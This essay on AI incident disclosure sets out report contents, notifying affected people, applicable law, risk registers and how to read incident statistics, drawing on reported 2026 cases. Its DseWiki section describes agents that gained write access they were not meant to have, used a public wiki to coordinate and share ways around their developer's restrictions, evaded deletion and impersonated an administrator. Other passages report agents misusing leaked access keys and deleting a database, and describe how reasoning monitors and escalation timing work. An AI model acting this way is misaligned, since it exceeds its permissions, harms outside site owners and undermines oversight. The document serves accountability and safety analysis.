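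The most serious cases have no deadline. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the open-ended track for large investigations. The rule would have allowed OpenAI to take longer to report the breach than it did. Complex cases need more time only for the full report, so OpenAI could keep the open-ended track for that and still promise a short factual notice within a few days.

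The rule also lets the company decide whether to publish. OpenAI said that the first six reports were not a complete list, did not reflect the full range of severity, and should not be used as evidence of how often such behavior occurs. An outsider therefore can't tell what OpenAI has left out. NDTV notes that the company had acknowledged some incidents only after others reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. OpenAI plans to work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria. In the meantime, it could publish how many cases employees flagged and how many it decided not to disclose, with a reason for each category.

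On September 9, Anthropic similarly promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

### What an adequate account contains

A first notice can cover the first four items below within days. The rest can follow in a full report.

- **The event.** Which models were involved, what they did, to whom, and whether it happened in training, testing or public use.
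- **The harm.** What the models took, changed or damaged, which other organizations they reached, and what readers should do to protect themselves.
- **The unknowns.** What the developer hasn't established yet, and when it will publish the next update.
- **The source of the discovery.** Whether the developer's own monitoring, an employee, a victim or a journalist found the problem first.
- **The dates.** When the event began and ended, and when the developer detected it, notified those affected and published. The timeline should include earlier warnings, with the reason nobody acted on them.
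- **The search.** Which records the developer checked for similar cases, which it didn't, and how serious a case had to be for the developer to count it.
- **The conditions.** What instructions the model had, which safeguards were switched off, and whether the task was possible.
- **The explanation.** The likely causes and the evidence for each, kept apart from the facts. If the evidence is only what the model wrote about itself, the account should make that clear.
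- **The repairs.** What the developer has changed, how it tested the changes, and whether anyone else has checked them.
- **The omissions.** What kinds of detail the developer withheld, and why.
- **The outside review.** Who carried it out, what period and records it covered, who paid, and what the developer could remove from the report.
- **The corrections.** What earlier versions got wrong, with the date of each change and the original wording still available.

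## Informing the people and communities affected

An account can contain every item on that list and still be useless to the people the model harmed. If the developer in the paracetamol case published such an account, a woman who had taken the tablets the night before would probably never see it. If she did, she would learn the failure rate and the date of the fix, but not that she needs to get medical help that day even if she feels well.

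Telling her is a separate job from publishing a report, and from coordinating a fix with another company.

| | Public incident report | Coordinated disclosure | Notice to affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Let others learn from the failure and judge the developer | Get a flaw fixed before attackers use it | Let people protect themselves, object or obtain a remedy |
| Addressee | Researchers, other developers, policymakers, the press | Whoever can fix the flaw | People harmed or at risk, including those who never used the system |
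| Trigger | The developer's rule on publication | A confirmed flaw | Harm, or a risk that the recipient can still reduce |
| Content | Causes, dates, evidence, repairs | Steps to reproduce the flaw | What happened to you, what to do now, where to complain |
| Timing | Days to months later | Before publication | As soon as the recipient can do something useful |
| Language | Technical, usually English | Technical | Plain, in the languages the recipients use |
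| What the recipient can do next | Check their own models, criticize, propose rules | Write a patch | See a doctor, replace a password, correct a record, complain, claim compensation |

OpenAI wrote its disclosure documents mainly for the first two audiences. When it introduced its September framework, OpenAI said it had previously tried to inform researchers, AI developers, policymakers and the general public about misalignment. A report under the framework covers what happened, any harm and how the company found out, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI has no deadline for reporting cases that affect outsiders, although it may publish an initial notice first, Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, the company may publish a flaw in somebody else's software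 to protect the rights or safety of third parties, but it still sends the private report to the vendor.

### The DseWiki case

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the decade before the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's agents were working on timed tasks that required looking things up on the web. The agents were supposed to have read-only access, but they found a way to write to the wiki and used it to pass each other answers and tips on getting around OpenAI's restrictions.

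| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 24 | Agents make their first successful edit |
| June 2 | The wiki's moderator notices what looks like spam and begins deleting it |
| June 16 | The agents begin a week in which they make about 13,000 edits |
| June 19 | Agents notice that pages are disappearing in alphabetical order and create backups with names beginning "ZZZ" |
| June 21 | Someone on OpenAI's own network browses the wiki |
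| June 22 | The edits stop, apart from a short burst on July 1 and 2 |
| Late July | The moderator's clean-up ends |
| Late August | Outside researchers discover the activity |
| September 4 | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| September 5 | OpenAI acknowledges the episode |
| September 7 | The European Commission confirms that it has an incident report from OpenAI |

Most of these dates come from the researchers' report. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) and *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) summarize that report. The researchers counted about 17,000 posts on DseWiki and about 1,000 more on other sites.

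Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator deleted pages by hand, one at a time, every evening for six weeks, spending at least a few minutes each evening and tens of hours in total. At the peak, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. Some agents also posed as one of the site's administrators, using an account with an almost identical name, according to the German news agency report *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*.

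The moderator had clues about who was responsible but no proof. Nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which many companies rent. About half the agents had chosen names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can use such a name on a wiki.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out. In *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters story that broke the news, Seetharaman and Satter cite two people who said officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The visit from OpenAI's network on June 21, a day before the edits stopped, suggests that some staff knew much earlier, 75 days before the story was published. Four people told Reuters that some in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to investigate more widely. OpenAI denied that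 its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

OpenAI said it had classified the episode as research because it resembled behavior the company had already reported. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," it wrote, and it had usually reported such findings in the technical documents that accompany new models. By contrast, OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach through the normal security incident response because the breach compromised the security of both companies. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately explain what it had known about the wiki or why it waited for the press.

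The classification is a defensible description of what engineers can learn from the episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* considers the distinction real and notes that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into the EU code's categories either. But classifying an event by what it reveals about the model leaves out the people it affected. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page lists the wiki as the party harmed, and an organization that started from that fact would have looked for someone to contact.

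Press accounts of OpenAI's September statement don't say when it told the moderator that the agents were its own, and the Reuters investigation mentions no message. OpenAI did say, according to SiliconANGLE, that it was still notifying parties its models had affected in less significant ways, which may include the moderator. If so, and if the message had not gone out by September 5, the moderator waited at least 76 days from the first visit to learn whose agents they were. There is no public evidence that OpenAI sent a message sooner.

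A note on June 21 would have let the moderator close the wiki to edits that evening, ask OpenAI for a list of every page its agents had made, and perhaps have OpenAI delete them. Instead the clean-up continued for five more weeks. People can reasonably disagree about whether the loss of tens of hours of someone's evenings on a dormant site deserved a public report in June, but it's much harder to justify not emailing the moderator.

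The reaction in September mostly concerned informing officials and the public. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, who wanted the law to ensure that the public hears about the next such incident. In *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei urged the EU's AI Office to examine models itself instead of relying on companies' reports. Either change would make a similar case harder to hide, but neither would require anyone to contact the moderator. The Commission had a formal report about the wiki by September 7 but wouldn't say when it had arrived.

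### Finding out who is affected

To identify who was affected, a developer should start from its records of what the model did. These are conversations for a chatbot and, for an agent, lists of every outside system it wrote to or logged in to. Anthropic notified the organizations its models had broken into. This is the easier case because a break-in has an identifiable victim.

The paracetamol flaw affects at least four groups:

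- Users with accounts, whom the developer can contact directly.
- Users without accounts, whom it can reach only if they come back.
- Customers of companies that build on the model, such as the pharmacy chain. The developer can't see who they are, so the pharmacy has to pass the message on.
- People who never used the chatbot, such as the child whose father asked about doses.

Searching the logs will miss some dangerous answers and flag some safe ones. If 20,000 of a day's 2 million answers are dangerous, an automatic checker that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones would flag 37,800 conversations, more than half of them safe, and miss 2,000 people who need the warning. These errors are acceptable if the message is worded as a possibility ("you may have been told") and asks for something easy, such as checking a packet, but not if it tells people they have been poisoned.

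The search also means going through conversations about people's health. A developer can limit the intrusion by letting software do the matching and showing staff only the totals, except where a user agrees to let someone read the conversation.

AI agents can affect people other than their users. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents, apparently OpenAI's, collected access keys that people had accidentally left on public web pages and used them to query an FBI crime statistics site. The agents also wrote one user's key into a publicly readable log on a Vanderbilt University page. The FBI lost little because the crime figures were already public, but the key's owner needed to be told about the problem in order to replace the key.

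### Choosing a channel and writing the notice

The developer should use a channel that the recipients already use. A chatbot user can get a message in the conversation where the bad answer appeared. A wiki moderator can get an email or a note on the site, in German. To reach people who never used the system, the developer will usually have to go through someone those people already deal with, such as a pharmacist or a patients' group.

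People may not take in a notice they are sent. In *Now I'm a bit angry*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) surveyed 413 people online and showed them data breaches that had exposed their email addresses. The participants had not known about 74% of the breaches. Some companies may never have notified them, and some notices probably went unread.

*You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 161 data breach notices that companies had sent to consumers. The notices were long and required advanced reading skills. Many played down the chance that the recipient was affected, and the notices often gave advice in dense paragraphs instead of a list.

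Lawmakers have tried to prevent this. California requires breach notices to use the headings "What Happened," "What Information Was Involved," "What We Are Doing," "What You Can Do," and "For More Information." The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires companies to avoid words that make a recall sound less serious, including "voluntary" and "precautionary." Both rules would also work well for AI notices. In the paracetamol notice, "What You Can Do" should come first, because someone who has taken too much may have only hours in which treatment works best.

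Companies have good reason to limit notifications, because people who get warnings every week stop reading them. A workable threshold is to notify individuals when they can still reduce the harm or have something to claim or correct. Under this threshold, a company wouldn't need to notify a user whose chatbot miscounted the letters in a word.

Legal advisers may also worry that a notice admits liability. A notice can give facts and advice without discussing fault. A company that delays a safety warning to protect its legal position may weaken that position if someone is hurt in the meantime.

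### Complaints, appeals and reporting back

A notice should tell people how to complain to the developer that something went wrong and how to appeal a decision, such as a refusal to pay for a moderator's lost time. Someone who did not make the original decision should handle the appeal. NIST's Measure 3.3 calls for both routes. Neither should require an account, since the moderator of DseWiki, for example, may never have had one with OpenAI.

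Some of the best evidence on how many harmed people would use such a route comes from medicine. In *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) took a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984. Reviewers read the medical records to identify injuries caused by negligence, and the researchers matched the patients against a statewide file of malpractice claims. Of 280 patients with negligent injuries, 8 had filed a claim, about 1.5% after adjusting for how the sample was drawn. Most of the claims in the sample came from patients for whom the reviewers had found no negligent injury.

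Filing a lawsuit takes far more effort than filling in a web form, so a decent complaint channel should hear from more than 1.5% of those affected. But people often don't use either because they don't know that an injury was avoidable or who caused it. If 5% of those affected complain, 40 complaints about paracetamol would mean 800 people were affected. A developer that compensates only those who complain will miss most of the people affected. It will also hear from people whose problem had another cause, so it needs to check complaints against its own records.

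*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on how people contest social media moderation. None of the several appeal designs tested made people see the process as fairer, or feel more in control of it, than having no appeal. Participants often used their appeals to dispute the rule or the use of automation as well as the decision itself. The experiment measured perceptions, so an appeal could still have corrected wrong decisions. The results suggest that an appeal form should leave room for objections to the rule, and that the person reading it should be able to act on them.

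A complaint needs the same prompt acknowledgement as any other report. The people who decide complaints should also be able to offer specific remedies, such as a correction, help repairing the damage, a refund or compensation. If they refuse, they should give reasons and the address of an outside body that can take the matter further.

Finally, the developer should tell people who complained what it found and changed, even if their own complaint was unsuccessful. Once the danger is over, it should also tell those who only received the notice, or they may keep avoiding a service that is now safe. A short public page can show how many people were notified, how many complained, and how many of those got a remedy.

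### One incident, three texts

In an invented case, a city council's chatbot gives people who write in Portuguese the wrong closing date for a winter heating payment. The developer of the underlying model could describe it in these ways:

| Reader | Text |
|---|---|
| Regulator | From January 12 to February 2, 2027, our model, running in a city council's benefits chatbot, gave a false closing date in about 1,900 of 2,300 Portuguese conversations on heating payments. We found no such error in 5,000 English ones. We suspect an outdated translation but have not confirmed it, and we cannot identify 640 of the users. |
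| Public | For three weeks, a council chatbot that uses our model told Portuguese speakers that they had missed the deadline for heating payments. They had not. We had tested the answers only in English, and other developers should check every language they offer. |
| Tenants, in Portuguese | You can still get the winter heating payment. Our chatbot may have told you that you were too late, and that was wrong. Apply by February 28 at any council office or by phone. If you went without heating or borrowed money because of this, tell us on the same number and we will look at your case. |

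The regulator's version contains the error rate, the suspected cause and the gap in the records. A tenant would have to read all of it to work out that the payment is still available. The third text states this in its first sentence, and it leaves out the model and the error rate because they would not help anyone to apply.

The 640 people the developer can't identify won't get that message directly. The council could put it on posters in its offices and ask Portuguese-speaking churches, shops and radio stations to pass it on. It could also extend the deadline, which would help even those who never hear about the mistake.

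### What the law requires

Most duties to inform individuals come from data protection and consumer law. They apply well to leaks and poorly to bad advice.

| Duty | Chatbot leaks medical questions | Chatbot gives the wrong dose | Agents fill a wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law: tell people about a breach of their personal data that is likely to put them at high risk | Very probably | No | Probably not |
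| California breach law: tell residents if someone has acquired certain unencrypted personal information | Probably, if the questions are linked to names | No | No |
| EU product safety law: tell identifiable customers about a recall or safety warning | No | Arguable | No |
| EU AI Act: tell people that a high-risk system helps to decide about them, and explain the decision | No | No | No |

Under Article 34 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organization responsible for the data must tell the people affected by a breach "without undue delay". It must explain in plain language what happened, the likely consequences, what it is doing about them, and whom to contact. If writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make an equally effective public announcement instead. When a pharmacy chain's help desk runs on another company's model, the pharmacy is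 usually the responsible organization, so the model's developer must alert the pharmacy, which must then alert its customers.

The product safety rules are the closest match for the paracetamol flaw because they exist to warn people about physical danger, but it is debatable whether a chatbot with no physical form is a "product" under them. For compensation, the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A person injured by a defective product can claim damages without proving negligence, and a court can order the company to hand over evidence. People who never learn that software caused their injury cannot benefit from these rules.

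Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Under Article 26, an organization that uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about people, for example in hiring or lending, must tell those people. Article 86 lets anyone seriously affected by such a decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think the Act has been broken can complain to a market surveillance authority.

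The notice duty in Article 26 is among the postponed high-risk obligations. The right to an explanation is in the same chapter as Article 73, so the same doubt applies to when it takes effect. Neither the Act nor California's SB 53 contains a general duty to tell the person who was hurt. In a case like DseWiki, telling the moderator is therefore very probably a matter of company policy, which gives companies a good reason to have one.

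### Harm spread thinly

Some harms are too small for any one person to pursue. Nolan reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. The teacher might have lost half an hour. But if agents took ten minutes from each of 60,000 site owners, the total would be 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and hardly any of the owners would complain.

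Individual letters still make sense when the developer has an address and the recipient needs to clean something up. For other cases, the developer could publish a dated list of every site where its agents wrote content, so that owners can check their own sites. It could also make a collective payment for the total damage, for instance by funding the volunteers who maintain open wiki software. This is less fair to whoever lost the most, so it should not rule out individual claims.

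### People who don't know an AI was involved

By September 10, a group of volunteers had traced what looked like agents' activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The volunteers could read the posts but couldn't link most of the sites to any company, so the owners of those sites had nobody to complain to. Some owners may have taken the posts for ordinary spam.

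The site owner doesn't know which company's address to use, so publishing a contact address won't solve this. One remedy is for developers to mark their agents' web traffic so that the owner can see in the site's logs who is responsible. The developer's network equipment, rather than the agent, has to add the mark, because the DseWiki agents chose their own names and used more than 3,700 of them. Another remedy is a shared lookup service, where a site owner proves control of a web address and asks whether any participating company's agents have written to it. Without that proof, a stranger could use the service to find out what a company's customers do online.

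When an AI system helps decide who gets a job or a loan, rejected applicants can't tell from the rejection letter whether a model was involved. Only the organization that made the decision can inform them, so developers should require customers by contract to notify applicants, and should supply a plainly worded notice that customers can use.

### Patterns that no single person can see

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that chose patients for extra medical care, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Among patients the software gave the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker. The software predicted how much a patient would cost, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.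 Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically chosen patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A Black patient who didn't get the extra care had no way to discover this. She knew her own illness, but not her score or the scores of white patients as sick as she was. If she had complained, the hospital could have replied truthfully that the software ignored race and that her score was below the cut-off.

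Individuals will struggle to detect even a large gap in how an AI tool treats different groups. If a hiring tool rejects 60% of one group and 50% of another, someone needs the results of roughly 390 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. An employer or developer may have those records, but an applicant has only their own result.

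The developer itself has to check whether its model makes more errors for some groups of people, and it should give the results to organizations that can act for those affected, such as patients' associations and unions. These organizations need the error rates for each group, the number of people affected and access to someone who can answer technical questions. Article 85 of the AI Act lets organizations as well as individuals complain to an authority, so an association could do so without first finding a member who can prove personal harm. But an association may not speak for everyone it claims to represent. Consulting several associations and letting individuals respond directly reduces the risk that a developer picks the most agreeable one.

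Each patient who was passed over also needs a letter, because correcting the algorithm doesn't reopen old decisions. The letter can acknowledge that nobody knows whether the bias changed that patient's result, and offer to have a doctor review the case.

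## Using reports to track risk over time

A developer can answer every report well and still not notice that the same failure keeps recurring. To track risks over time, it needs a *risk register*, a running list of known risks that records each one's owner, estimated likelihood and severity, and current safeguards. Outside reports are most valuable when they show that the register is wrong.

### How one report changes the register

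Suppose the developer already has an entry for wrong medicine doses when the woman with the cold reports the paracetamol answer. Her report could change the entry like this:

| Part of the entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Wrong doses of single medicines | Wrong doses, including of combined remedies |
| Likelihood | Below 1 in 10,000 answers | About 1 in 500 for questions about combined remedies |
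| Severity | High | High |
| Safeguards | Training on dosing questions | The same, plus a filter for combined remedies |
| Tests | 200 questions about single medicines | The same, plus 300 about combined remedies |
| Past logs | Not searched | Search of the last six months under way |

The entry's owner first has to decide whether the report belongs under a known risk or needs a new entry. Editors of the AI Incident Database face a similar choice, and they call an event a "variant" if its causes, harms and system resemble those of an incident already recorded, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). Grouping reports too broadly can hide a separate danger, while splitting them too finely makes one common problem look like many rare ones. A workable rule is to link two reports if the same safeguard should have stopped both.

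The likelihood should change only after an engineer has measured how often the bad answer appears. The register should also separate real harm from demonstrations, as Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) do in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 failures and weaknesses of AI agents. They classify a July 2025 incident as real harm because a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists that case as a demonstration because nobody documented any harm to a customer. A demonstration can justify a higher likelihood, but it shouldn't add to the number of people hurt.

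Staff should then turn the report into a test and run it on every later model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during a hacking exercise. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Such a test stops being useful if its questions end up in the training data, because a model can learn the answers and still have the flaw.

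A report may justify searching past logs, as OpenAI's disclosure did for Anthropic. The search is worth the effort when the harm is severe or a safeguard that staff trusted has failed. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, it found that complex cheating became more common during training. The evidence was in the records before the breach, but nobody had looked for it.

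A developer can search only the records it has kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers retain agents' activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. Keeping everything indefinitely would create a privacy risk. One compromise is to keep logs from agent tests for years and private conversations for much less time, but the developer then can't tell how long an old chatbot flaw went unnoticed.

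### OpenAI's changes to escalation

A register is of little use if warnings don't reach anyone who can act on them. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff saw several warning signs and let the tests continue. In August 2026 the company described new rules for escalating such signs.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The test that led to the breach had no such monitoring. When a monitor flags something, the system alerts researchers and security engineers.

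OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes two different 30-minute periods. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both periods run in full, an agent could continue for an hour after a monitor first detects its behavior. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

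The most important change is that doubt now leads to a pause. Under the new rule, the responders who let the hacking test continue on June 27 would have had to show that the alert was false, which it wasn't. But the rule might not have applied. The June alert came from a network security tool, after agents probed the network for openings, whereas OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning. The rule would also have applied only if somebody had rated the alert as one of the most severe.

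OpenAI was still developing the rest of the protocol in August. It plans to define which behaviors staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents and evasion of another company's security controls. It also plans to decide who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify affected people and approve a restart. Authority over restarts matters because OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after the July 5 alert.

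False alarms are the main drawback. Pausing a large training run is expensive, and staff who are paged every night for nothing will be tempted to rate the next alert as less severe. OpenAI could guard against this by having someone outside the team review a sample of downgraded alerts.

OpenAI says the protocol handles problems that automated monitoring or employees detect. An urgent message from outside should be able to trigger the same alert. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

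### Why counts mislead

Reports can increase because more people are using a model, even if the model isn't getting worse. Suppose a developer gets 30 reports of dangerous medical answers in one year and 60 in the next, while use triples from 10 million to 30 million sessions. The rate falls from 3 reports per million sessions to 2.

An engineer who wants to know whether a safeguard works should look at the rate, but a health official planning for poisonings should look at the total, which may have doubled.

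Both figures also depend on how many people bother to report. The number of reports is the number of sessions, times the incidents per session, times the share of incidents that somebody reports. The last of these is usually unknown, and 60 reports are compatible with very different years:

| | Sessions | Share reported | Incidents | Incidents per million sessions | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
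| Year 1 | 10 million | 10% | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Year 2, reporting unchanged | 30 million | 10% | 600 | 20 | 60 |
| Year 2, after publicity or a new bounty | 30 million | 20% | 300 | 10 | 60 |
| Year 2, after the form becomes harder to find | 30 million | 5% | 1,200 | 40 | 60 |

The number of reports can change without a matching change in risk. A newspaper story or a new bounty can double the share of incidents that people report, which doubles the number of reports even if the number of incidents stays the same. If a redesign hides the reporting form, reports can fall even as the model becomes more dangerous.

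Drug regulators also have trouble using report counts to track risk. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which covers 20,854 German reports, notes that media attention, new legal requirements and a drug's novelty can all affect how much people report, and that nobody can separate these effects. Companies' own figures are just as hard to interpret. For example, the number of accounts a developer bans for misuse partly depends on how much it spends on detection, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out.

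A developer can solve this problem by measuring harm directly instead of waiting for reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the reactions to eye drops that people reported unprompted with those found in a study that actively looked for them, both per 10,000 daily doses. A developer can make the same comparison by checking a random sample of its sessions. If it checks a million sessions from the second year and finds 20 dangerous answers, the true rate is about 20 per million. People reported 2 per million, so about 10% of incidents led to a report, and the second row of the table is the right one.

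Even rough data can help distinguish an increase in harm from an increase in use. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) first defined who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period, then estimated harm and exposure separately. In their main example, they asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when American users sought support about it. No source had complete data, so they combined estimates of chatbot use with figures published by OpenAI, which reported, for example, that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

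| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

One estimate gives a 59% probability that chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm still grew, and a 10% probability that both use and harm per conversation rose. In the remaining cases, the data were inconclusive. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots respond as ChatGPT does, which may be wrong for the role-playing chatbots popular with teenagers. It also relies on OpenAI's own grading of ChatGPT's answers.

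The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice require some developers to collect data on their systems after release. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither prescribes how to analyze the data, so two developers could comply fully and still publish figures that aren't comparable with each other.

### Estimating how many incidents were missed

A developer with two separate sources can estimate how many incidents both of them missed. If its internal monitoring finds 40 incidents in a year, outsiders report 25, and 10 appear on both lists, the developer knows of 55 different incidents (40 + 25 − 10).

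Outsiders reported 10 of the 40 incidents that monitoring found, or a quarter. If they also reported a quarter of all incidents, their 25 reports imply a total of about 100 (40 × 25 ÷ 10). Monitoring and outsiders together found 55 (40 + 25 − 10), which leaves about 45 that neither found.

This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. It also works for manufacturing defects when two inspectors check the same items, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version to deaths at sea. It finds that existing records cover 53% to 72% of fatal incidents and omit between 608 and 1,390.

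The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that outsiders are no more likely to report an incident because monitoring can see it too. That is rarely true. An agent that crashes a website will probably set off an internal alarm and annoy the site's owner, while a subtly wrong answer may escape both. When both sources notice the same conspicuous cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. The error can be big:

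| Kind of incident | Actual number | Found by monitoring | Reported by outsiders | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| Quiet | 280 | 28 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 300 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

The bottom row has the same 40, 25 and 10 as before, so the estimate is still 100, but there were 300 incidents and nobody saw 245 of them. Estimating conspicuous and quiet incidents separately would fix this in theory, but the quiet ones have only a single overlapping case, which is far too little to rely on.

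The estimate can also be too high. If monitoring mostly covers tests and outsiders see only public use, the lists will barely overlap even if there are few incidents. The same happens if staff don't notice that two records describe the same incident, or if they record only who found it first. A developer using this method should record every source for each incident.

The estimate is also unreliable when the overlap is small. With 8 incidents on both lists instead of 10, it would be 125, and with 12 it would be 83. It is safest to treat 100 as a rough minimum, because the most common problem is probably that both lists tend to include the same conspicuous cases. Even a rough minimum is useful to a manager who believed the company had found every incident.

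### What public databases are good for

A developer's reports cover only its own models, while public databases collect failures from across the industry. The two best-known databases work very differently.

Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what counts as an incident. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, most of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost entirely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies clusters of stories about AI. Language models then decide whether each cluster describes an incident (actual harm),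 a hazard (possible harm) or neither, and write a summary from the top three articles. The OECD doesn't verify the results.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Who decides what to include | Human editors | Language models |
| Entries for the DseWiki takeover | One | At least three |
| Main strength | Careful, specific entries | Speed and breadth |
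| Main weakness | Coverage depends on what volunteers and editors look for | Duplicates and factual errors |

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had about 18,935 entries by November 2026. Many of the hazards it lists are only news about AI, such as a forecast that automation could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centers, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components.

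Individual entries can misdate an incident or merge it with another, as happened with the DseWiki takeover. The AI Incident Database has one entry, correctly dated May 24, 2026. In the OECD monitor, the machine-written summary of *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* puts the start in May 2023, and the summary of *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* puts it in spring 2024. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, merges the case with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who counted entries by the year in the summary would find one takeover in 2023 and another in 2024.

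The wrong years may come from articles that gave the date only as "this spring", so the model had to infer the year. The duplicates more clearly come from the OECD's practice of adding articles to an event for four days. It warns that later articles are likely to end up as separate events, and stories about the wiki ran for weeks. The Hugging Face breach also has several entries. The summary of one, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is contradictory because it lists breaches at outside companies but also states that no agents left OpenAI's network.

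Duplicates can badly distort a trend. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Human editing avoids most of these errors but has biases of its own. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, and about 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) attributes this cluster to a deliberate search of older local news, prompted by reports of faked election videos. The search preserved cases that the international press had ignored, but Atherton, the editor, warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency.

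In agent security, the share of reported cases that involve real harm depends heavily on who publishes, and even a single writer can change it. In the registry that Kumar and colleagues built, 24% of the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent acted involved real harm. That share rises to 31% without the cases first published on one security website, and to 40% without those from the ten largest sources.

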